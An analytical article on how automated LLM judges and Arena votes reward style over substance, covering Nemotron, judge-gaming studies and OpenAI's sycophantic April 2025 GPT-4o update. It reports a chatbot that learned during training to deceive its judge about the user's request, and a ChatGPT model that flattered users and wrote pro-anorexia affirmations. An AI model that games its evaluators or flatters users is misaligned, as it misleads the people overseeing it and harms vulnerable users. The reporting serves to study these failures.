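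### Which faults cost the most

Most developers don't intend to deceive a judge, but their models can still benefit from what it happens to reward. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) studied this on Arena-Hard. Four judge models rated answers on five criteria and gave an overall verdict, and the study compared these ratings across the tested models. A correlation of 1 between a criterion and the overall verdict means that they rise and fall exactly together.

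| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The high correlation for style doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because the same judge produced all the ratings and a good general impression could have raised every one of them. Correctness also has a high correlation, as one would expect if the better models were both more accurate and better written.

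A second experiment is more informative because it changes one trait at a time. Feuer and colleagues took answers from their top-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and made them worse in different ways. GPT-4o mini then judged the altered answers.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact reversed or altered | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
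| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The researchers introduced factual errors by making changes such as turning a claim that something always held into a claim that it never did. The judge penalized these errors much less than sarcasm or brevity. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the altered answers contained one wrong statement among many right ones, while the sarcasm ran through the whole text. Extreme compression may also have made some answers hard to follow, although GPT-4o mini, which did the rewriting, was told not to remove any factual claims. Still, a user who needed the altered fact would be worse off with the wrong answer than with a rude or terse one.

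Feuer and colleagues also checked whether training that raised the judge's scores improved anything else. They combined 19 existing tests that have answer keys, 152,380 items in total, into a benchmark called SOS-Bench. They tested three fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models before and after direct preference optimization, a method Meta also used for Maverick. The table lists each model by the name of its earlier training data.

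| Model | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The Arena-Hard score rose every time, and the knowledge score fell every time by more than its half-point margin of error. The changes in instruction-following were too small to distinguish from noise. The Magpie model became safer and slightly less knowledgeable, but its Arena-Hard score more than doubled, so that score alone gives a misleading picture of how much the model improved.

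*Style Outweighs Substance* goes further, claiming in its abstract that judges' preferences do not correlate with measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. This table doesn't fully support that claim, since the model whose judge score rose most also gained most in safety. But three models are too few to establish a pattern. Feuer and colleagues tested only Arena-Hard and warn against assuming that every automatic benchmark has the same biases.

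### Nemotron: first with the judges, ninth with voters

In October 2024 NVIDIA released Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. According to NVIDIA's download page, *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct*, the model ranked first on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval's verified list on 1 October.

The training signal came from people, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes. Three to five paid annotators compared each pair of answers and rated how much better one was than the other. They could not declare a tie but could reject both answers. NVIDIA discarded the pairs on which they disagreed most or had no clear overall preference, leaving 7,118. It trained a reward model to predict ratings of helpfulness, then trained it further on these preferences, giving strong ones more weight. Finally, the chatbot wrote four answers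 to each prompt, and an algorithm called REINFORCE shifted it towards answers that the reward model scored above the average of the other three.

Wang and colleagues disclosed in their paper that they used MT-Bench, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, to choose among copies of the model saved at different points in training. Choosing the copy that a judge scores highest tends to raise the model's final score from that judge, much as privately testing variants does on Arena.

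| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, its starting point | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.3 | 39.3 | 8.49 | 1,665 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.2 | 52.4 | 8.81 | 1,620 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 57.5 | 8.74 | 1,752 |

Training on a fairly small amount of preference data apparently enabled a 70-billion-parameter model to outperform one almost six times its size, as well as the best commercial models of the time. Its answers also became 27% longer. Wang and colleagues took the high length-controlled score as a sign that the extra text was useful. The score suggests that length alone didn't win over the judge, but it doesn't adjust for layout or tone.

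When Wang and colleagues trained the chatbot with PPO instead of REINFORCE, using the same reward model and prompts, it scored only 58.6 on Arena-Hard, 26 points lower. They found that REINFORCE was much better at raising the reward. The difference therefore seems to come from how far training pushed the chatbot towards the reward model's preferences, not from any new information about what makes an answer good.

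One of their examples shows how style and substance can improve together. Asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", Nemotron called it "a sweet question", listed the letters one by one and correctly counted three. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the original Llama all answered two. The compliment only affected the style, but writing out the letters probably helped Nemotron find the right answer.

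NVIDIA did not claim a general improvement. In a discussion thread titled *Metrics compared to 3.1-70b Instruct by Meta*, a user called ID0M asked whether Meta's original was better. The reply, evidently from the team that built NVIDIA's model, said that it was "not expected to be better on math, coding etc." than the original. Based on the three automatic benchmarks, the team expected people to prefer the model's answers, and was testing this on Arena.

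Nemotron did well on the Arena, but not as well as the judges had suggested. On 24 October it had 1,267 points and ranked ninth, or 26th under style control. By an April 2025 snapshot it had fallen to 35th, or 57th under style control, but this was mostly because of newer models and is weak evidence of what voters thought of it. Style control lowered it by 17 places in October and 22 in April, so much of its appeal to voters evidently came from length and formatting. The judges may have overrated it for the same reason.

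Some of the gap between first place and ninth could be because Arena ranked strong models that the automatic leaderboards had not yet tested. Wang and colleagues also pointed out that GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in all three benchmarks, was generally considered weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It may have missed cases where those models' answers were better than Nemotron's.

NVIDIA was more open about Nemotron than Meta was about Maverick. It released the model it had advertised, published the data and training method, and added the disappointing style-controlled rank to its own page. It also made clear that Nemotron was tuned for preferences. The scores were misleading only to readers who took first place on three automatic benchmarks to mean that Nemotron was the most capable model.

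### Other open models that judges overrated

Automatic judges placed Nemotron and another open-weight model, Athene-v2-Chat, among the leaders. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a collection of the benchmark's judgments on 72 models, Nemotron has an average score of 0.715, Athene-v2-Chat has 0.716, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 0.714. The judge scored the three almost equally, although style-adjusted human votes had put Nemotron only 26th.

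An earlier case is Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, which Snorkel AI built from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and trained on preferences from PairRM, a small model that ranks answers. The leaderboard entry used the best of 16 attempts at each AlpacaEval instruction. In March 2024 it had an uncorrected win rate of 34.9%, against 29.0% for Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model. Its answers were almost twice as long as Opus's. Correcting for length lowered its win rate to 30.0% and raised Opus's to 40.4%. The correction brings AlpacaEval's overall ranking closer to Arena's, so the uncorrected score probably overstated how well the model would have done with human voters.

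Length correction did not end such scores. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* lists a community entry based on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with a length-controlled win rate of 76.7%. GPT-4o has 57.5% against the same baseline. If these were shares of human votes, the Arena score formula would put the small model about 155 points ahead of GPT-4o, a wider gap than between the two versions of Maverick. Such a lead is hard to believe for a model this small, and probably reflects the judge's taste more than people's.

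### Current safeguards, and how one model got past them

Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval* still relies on its length correction, which includes a penalty against truncated answers, and on separating verified results from community ones. The constant reply has the highest score in its results file, 86.46%, and is labelled adversarial. The maintainers warn in the documentation that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy. MT-Bench has the least protection, because it uses the same questions as in 2023 and does not adjust its grades for length or formatting.

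Arena-Hard has changed the most. As Yorke (2026) explains in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, the official setup of its second version uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge and applies style control. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is an alternative judge. As in Li and colleagues' first version, the judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. Version 2 also has a creative writing section alongside the difficult prompts.

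*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) showed that a model can get past these safeguards. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, were studying which judges work well for training other models. They trained small judge models to imitate the verdicts of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, then trained chatbots to score highly with the small judges. One chatbot, based on Llama 3.1 8B, almost matched OpenAI's o3 on Arena-Hard with style control switched on.

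| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

The small model won by giving answers that misled the judge about what the user had asked for and how well they met the request. It had not become as good as o3. It won more than 95% of the time without style control, and style control lowered that by only a few points, so its advantage came from something other than length and formatting.

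The chatbot discovered this trick because training rewarded whatever raised the judge's score, whereas Zheng, Pang and colleagues had written theirs by hand in 2024. In a closely related run, the chatbot's scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 of that chatbot's answers and found the same deception throughout. A developer could therefore produce such a model without intending to cheat, although reading a few of its answers would reveal the problem.

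A second judge is not a reliable check either. Some of the small judges gave a verdict at once, while others reasoned first. Chatbots trained against the quick judges earned ever higher scores from them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, which exposed the problem. Chatbots trained against the reasoning judges fooled gpt-oss-120b as well, and the most successful ones also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. Adding warnings about manipulation to gpt-oss-120b's instructions did not help.

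The experiment used GPT-4.1 as the Arena-Hard judge, so it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5, the official choice, would be fooled to the same degree. Chatbots trained from two Qwen models also scored lower on the benchmark than the one trained from Llama. Still, the safeguard failed against one small open model under one of the benchmark's two standard judges, so it can't guarantee that a score is reliable.

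Even for honest entries, an automatic judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. In October 2026, Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts three times, using the same answers each time. The overall scores were similar, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but between any two runs the verdict changed on an average of 21.2% of the prompts, for instance from a win to a tie. Most of these changes cancelled out in the overall score, but they would not cancel out for a developer who used each verdict as a training example.

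Yorke also rewrote the judge's instructions to make factual and technical accuracy the first priority. This changed the result on 26.9% of prompts, somewhat more than a simple rerun did, but moved the overall score by only half a point. Testing a single pair of models can't show whether the two were about equally accurate or the judge weighs errors in much the same way whatever its instructions.

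Small changes in the total can shift a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three identical runs when compared with Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models. A developer who repeated the test and reported only the best run could have gained four places without changing the model.

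## Flattery, warmth and emojis in ChatGPT releases

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's tone many times since the start of 2025, making it more cheerful, then plainer, then warmer again. In the cases the company has explained, the pressure came from ChatGPT's users rather than from a leaderboard. They rated answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, tried new versions in small tests, and complained loudly when they disliked a release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models may exploit quirks in the people judging them "rather than actually improving the responses". This is close to tuning a model to the tastes of leaderboard voters, except that the people judging ChatGPT are also OpenAI's customers.

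### Emojis up, emojis down

OpenAI was already choosing versions by popularity in 2024. On 12 August it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because experiments and comments suggested that users tended to prefer the new version. The company said in its *Model Release Notes* that it could not tell users exactly how the answers differed, because measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. This meant OpenAI could choose a version that people liked without knowing what they liked about it.

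On 29 January 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had become "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage" and asked users what they thought. On 27 March it released a version that early testers found slightly more concise, with fewer emojis and heading levels. OpenAI presented this as making the answers less cluttered. It did not say whether replies to its January question had prompted the change.

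### Five days in April

The next update caused far more trouble. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. In its notes for that day, OpenAI called the changes to GPT-4o's responses "subtle" and said they made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

Users found that the model flattered them and agreed with nearly anything. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. The user was testing the model, but someone who was really ill could have made the same request.

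By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model was in general use for less than a week, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two post-mortems.

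### How the thumbs-up changed the training

OpenAI published that first explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May, which describes how it usually updates a ChatGPT model. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns.

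The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so OpenAI had reason to expect the signal to help, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can reply with either candid advice or praise. The main signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal, which predicts how users will rate each reply, gives the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

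| Weights in the reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% main, 30% thumbs | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 60% main, 40% thumbs | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The main signal scores candour above flattery in every row, but training pushes the model towards flattery once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight.

The middle row also suggests why testing each change separately might not reveal the danger. The candid reply still leads there by 0.02. If a second change to the training added 0.03 to the flattering reply's score, it would not change the winner on its own, because the candid reply starts 0.20 ahead. Combined with the new weights, it would put the flattering reply ahead by 0.01. OpenAI similarly reported that several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial when tested individually but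 may have produced the sycophancy together.

OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and it called its account an early assessment. It named the thumbs signal as a likely amplifier, not as the only cause. It had also seen memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. In the shorter post-mortem, OpenAI said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating given right after a reply can't reflect whether the user will later tire of being flattered.

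### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety evaluations, which concentrated on harm done by malicious users. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

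OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. In these tests, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs ratings to help decide whether the training had worked. If users rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter will pass this test. The same problem arises when a developer trains a model on Arena votes and then ranks it on Arena. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the signals needed to show sycophancy in enough detail.

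Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. These testers are experienced model designers who talk to each new version before launch, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

The model's numbers were good, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers were the only part of the review that didn't depend on ratings or on tests designed in advance, so their doubts should have counted for more. Still, the decision was harder at the time than it looks now, because testers often dislike something about a new version, and a company that stopped every launch for that reason would release very little.

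It is still odd that the A/B test went well and the public release went so badly. OpenAI hasn't published the test's results, so outsiders can't tell how large the preference was. A simple count of preferences would favour a version that 60% of users mildly prefer and 40% find unbearable. The wider release also let people post the worst answers publicly, and flattery probably looks sillier when it is aimed at someone else.

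OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities.

### GPT-5 and the opposite complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default for all logged-in users. The default style was "clear, neutral, and adaptable", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Users could instead choose from four personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, of which only Listener was described as warm. On the same day, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT.

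Willison (2025) looked through the ChatGPT forum on Reddit the next day and found that the biggest complaint was losing GPT-4o (*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relented within a day. He said in a statement, which Willison reproduced on 8 August, that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide for how long.

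On 12 August OpenAI restored GPT-4o to the model menu by default for all paying users. VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again. He also said OpenAI was working on a personality for GPT-5 that would be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 Update With New Modes* (2025). The phrase "to most users" suggests that OpenAI already believed its users were divided.

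OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5 on 15 August, saying people had found the first version "too reserved and professional". The new one would make small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or "Great start", or briefly recognise the user's circumstances. OpenAI distinguished this from sycophancy, which it defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy over the previous personality.

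That definition is narrower than the problem OpenAI had described in May. A model can agree with a delusion or encourage a rash decision without complimenting the user, so whether the 15 August reassurance is convincing depends on what the internal tests measured. "Good question" is also similar to the openings that readers had mocked in Meta's experimental Maverick four months earlier. A brief opening like this before a correct answer does little harm, but it gives the user no information.

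Users complained about several things in August 2025, including warmth. Altman said on 8 August that the system that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower modes had broken for part of the previous day, making the model seem "way dumber". Some people were upset at losing, without warning, a tool they had built their work around. OpenAI later said that subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It did not say how many people gave each reason.

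### Dials for warmth, and more corrections

OpenAI soon let users set the tone themselves. On 12 November 2025 it released GPT-5.1, which it called more conversational, with a revised list of presets that included Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky. On 19 December it added separate controls for turning warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists up or down. Headers, lists and emojis are among the features that researchers had measured in Arena votes.

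Most people probably leave such settings alone, so the default still matters, and OpenAI kept adjusting it. The table lists changes to tone and layout from OpenAI's two sets of release notes.

| Date | Model | Change that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer and more familiar |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | More conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting its tone |
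| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless caveats, less overly declarative phrasing |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |

OpenAI released the more conversational version of GPT-5.2 and the more measured one only 19 days apart. A model can be both, but the two aims are in tension, and OpenAI seems to have been adjusting the model in response to users' reactions. It said that the 3 March update directly reflected user feedback, and that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

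The teasers are the most suspicious item on the list, because an answer that ends by promising three more surprising facts gives the user a reason to send another message. A model could learn to write them from a reward for longer conversations, from training on web pages full of such phrases, or from thumbs-up ratings, if users like being offered more. OpenAI removed the teasers without explaining where they came from.

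### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that feedback from users who liked GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that the new controls were in place, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API.

OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o, compared with the 30 days it gave for GPT-4.5 and the 90 for o3 in May. It did not give way this time, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users in open revolt over the plan, partly because they found the newer model's personality cold by comparison.

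OpenAI doesn't say whether the 0.1% figure refers to all ChatGPT users or only to those who could choose GPT-4o. Only paying users had the model in their menus, and they had to select it in place of the default. If the figure covers all users, and if we assume for illustration that 5% of them paid, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day. That is still a small minority, but it may be a lot of people, since 0.1% of the more than 700 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2025 would be about 700,000.

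When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, fans also complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to ChatGPT's subscribers only in July. People can evidently grow attached to a model in a few months, so part of the anger over GPT-4o may have been about losing a familiar model, whatever its tone.

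### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and gave guidance on formatting. The version of 29 October 2026, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, drops much of the detailed style guidance and starts from five broad values, including care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as attending to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

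Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the deleted material included sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which were not about style and deserved more prominence. Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage that bears directly on the events of April 2025. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need its abilities. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model should raise that possibility but leave the decision to the user.

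The passage explains the fault in a thumbs-up reward well, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI has fixed the fault. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, as OpenAI noted in its second post-mortem, and the company still released the flattering model. What the model learns depends on the rewards used in training, which OpenAI hasn't published. There have been few outside checks. Some users still say that ChatGPT flatters them as much as ever, but a TechRadar journalist ran five tests for *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, too few to settle the question, and came away with a different impression.

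### Were users exploited, divided or just loud?

The April update partly fits the view that OpenAI harmed its users by pursuing engagement. OpenAI rewarded a model for pleasing people, and the model learned to please them in ways that could hurt them.

Research on sycophancy makes this mechanism plausible. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed existing human preference judgments and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their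 experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so thumbs-up feedback would have counted these conversations as successes.

A thumbs-up records approval of one answer, not time spent in the app, so "engagement" is not quite the right word for the April reward. Interconnects describes OpenAI's A/B tests as measuring engagement time, but OpenAI's own phrase, "usage patterns", is vaguer and referred to the decision to launch, not to the training. Neither of OpenAI's post-mortems lists time spent among the rewards. The evidence better supports the charge that OpenAI was careless with approval ratings than the charge that it trained ChatGPT to be addictive.

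Another possible explanation is that users want different things and no default can satisfy them all, a point OpenAI made in April 2025. This explains the later history better than exploitation does. The complaints that GPT-4o was annoying and that GPT-5 was cold may have come from different people. Even one person may want encouragement with a first poem and a blunt answer about a tax form. If preferences vary this much, it makes sense to offer controls for warmth and emojis. Figures on how many people use these controls, and whether they turn them up or down, would be a good test of this explanation, but OpenAI gave none when it introduced them.

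Letting people choose their model doesn't remove the danger that Cheng and colleagues found, because a person in a quarrel may well choose the model that takes their side. A model can be warm without agreeing, for example by acknowledging that a quarrel sounds painful while still telling the user that they owe an apology. If people mainly want the acknowledgement, OpenAI can provide it with little loss of honesty, but it can't do the same if they want agreement. Studies that compare only a warm, agreeable model with a cool, critical one can't show whether people want warmth or agreement. Arena's voters lean towards cheerful answers, but only slightly once length and formatting are controlled for, and their votes don't separate warmth from agreement either.

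The remaining possibility is that OpenAI was reacting to a small, vocal group. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are not a random sample of its hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's return to "a subset" of its Plus and Pro subscribers. The 0.1% figure also supports this explanation, because even allowing for doubts about what it measures, few people selected GPT-4o each day by January 2026. It is weaker evidence about August 2025, because OpenAI made its newer models warmer in the months between.

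This argument also applies to the April rollback, which is a problem for anyone who uses it only against GPT-4o's admirers. In April, the users in the A/B test had liked the new model, and the complaints came from people who chose to speak up. If OpenAI had trusted the test and ignored the complaints, it would have kept the sycophantic version. The complainers were right because of what the model was doing to people, regardless of how many complained. A count of satisfied users doesn't measure whether an answer is good for the person who receives it.

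On balance, careless use of approval ratings probably explains the April update, and real differences between users explain most of what came after. OpenAI could test this by giving randomly chosen users a warmer or cooler default for several months. The sample would include users who complain without treating them as representative of everyone. OpenAI would need to record more than ratings, for instance whether people acted on wrong answers, how they felt about the advice weeks later, and which version they kept when offered a choice.

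### Did Arena votes play a part?

OpenAI does not mention Arena or any other outside leaderboard in either post-mortem. The preferences it describes, including the side-by-side comparisons, came from its own ChatGPT users, and they are enough to explain the flattery without Arena.

OpenAI wrote that its reward signals come from "a variety of sources" and did not list them all, so Arena can't be ruled out. The company had access to Arena data and had tested unreleased models on the site, but it is not publicly known whether it used any of this to train or select GPT-4o's updates. The experimental Maverick and the April GPT-4o appeared within the same month and both tended to praise the user, but two companies that train on people's approval could arrive at that style independently.

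Later changes are weak evidence in the other direction. In May 2026 OpenAI cut back on long, bullet-heavy answers in ChatGPT, although such answers tend to win votes on Arena. The evidence is weak because, with style control, shorter answers needn't lower a model's rank. Arena's records of private tests would show whether OpenAI had tried candidates for the April update on Arena. Only OpenAI's training records would show whether it had learned from the votes.

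## Why developers want a high Arena rank

A high Arena rank gives a developer a simple claim to advertise. Journalists repeat it, bettors wager on the rankings, and some customers reportedly ask about the rank before they buy. This publicity is easy to document, but the rank's effect on sales, investment and careers is much harder to measure, because a model that ranks well usually has other merits too.

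### Launch announcements and headlines

Meta put the Arena score of the experimental version of Maverick in the opening summary of its Llama 4 announcement in April 2025. Even a modest result can be worth reporting, as when Google included Gemma 4's score in its 2026 technical report although the model ranked only 43rd.

Journalists often put the rank in the headline. The full headline of Tom's Guide's *Google drops new Gemini model* (November 2024) says the model "goes straight to the top of the LLM leaderboard". The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0* (2026) introduced a new model from the Chinese search company Baidu as China's best on Arena, where it ranked eighth overall in mid-January with 1,460 points. Its successor, Ernie 5.1, ranked 13th in April. Arena announced on X that it was now the highest-ranked model from a Chinese lab and that it came first in the "Legal & Government" category. Arena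 has so many categories that a developer can often find one in which its model ranks first.

The news value of a high rank doesn't last long. In July, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, led with Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, entering the overall top ten. The report listed the model 12th with 1,489 points in early September and 22nd with 1,488 in late November, after newer models had passed it. Over the same eleven weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost two points and fell from second place to eighth, and Google replaced Anthropic in all of the top three places.

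IT之家 reminds readers that the votes reflect subjective preference, not absolute ability, and that it treats gaps within the margin of error as ties. Yet when Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place, two points ahead of fourth, the site still put the ranking in its headline on 23 November.

### November 2024

Competition between developers helped make Arena important. Wei-Lin Chiang, one of its leaders, recalled in Latent Space's *In the Arena* that the site struggled after its launch in 2023, and partly credited its recovery to the rivalry between developers, "because always number one is number one".

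That rivalry was especially visible in late 2024:

| Date | Model | Place on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Google's Gemini-Exp-1114 | Joint first with an OpenAI model from September |
| 20 November | OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest (20241120) | First |
| 21 November | Google's Gemini-Exp-1121 | Joint first with OpenAI's new model |
| 6 December | Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 | First |

Google only tied with OpenAI on the two November dates, but Arena announced the first result as "Massive News" and the second as "huge news again" in a post reproduced by TestingCatalog (2024). Willison (2024) covered the exchange as it happened in *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121*, and complained mostly about the models' names.

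Singh and colleagues' *The Leaderboard Illusion* treats Google's quick return to the top as a sign that it was testing several variants at once. The dates partly support this. Gemini-Exp-1114 collected more than 6,000 votes over about a week, according to Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model*. If Gemini-Exp-1121 needed a similar amount of time, it was already on Arena before OpenAI took the lead on 20 November, so Google can't have built it in response.

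But Google could have had two models on the site without picking them from a large batch. The second may have been a later version from the same training effort. Google may also have finished a model and waited for a good moment to release it. Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024) reported that when Google retook first place on 6 December, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, pointed out that the date was Gemini's first anniversary. If Google chose that date for the anniversary, it could also have timed a release around a rival's launch.

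Voters probably did prefer the second November model to the first. It scored 20 points more, and if each model had about 6,000 votes, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about six points. Length and formatting don't seem to explain the whole gain. The first model had dropped to fourth place under style control, according to The Decoder, while the second reached second place on the adjusted list. These results don't show how many other candidates Google had tried.

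Singh and colleagues also cite 4 March 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top, but this is weaker evidence because each company needed only one new model. Arena's testing records could settle the November case. If Google tested models in parallel, the records would contain votes from the same week for several Google variants, most of which it never released. If Google timed its release, they would contain votes for one finished model, followed by a delay. Google had ten unreleased models on Arena in early 2025, so parallel testing a few months earlier is quite plausible, though it could have timed its releases as well.

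### Customers, careers and investors

Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, said in the Lenny's Podcast episode *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025) that business customers ask AI companies' salespeople why they should buy a model that is "only number five" on Arena. He also said that researchers had told Surge they could only get promoted that year by climbing the leaderboard, even though they expected this to make their model less accurate.

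Chen named none of these people and sells a competing kind of evaluation. The remark about customers is easy to believe, because Jung and colleagues also found that companies use leaderboards to choose models. The claim about promotions rests on Chen's word. If it is true, researchers whose promotions depend on the rank have a reason to tune for it even when a more accurate model would be better for the company.

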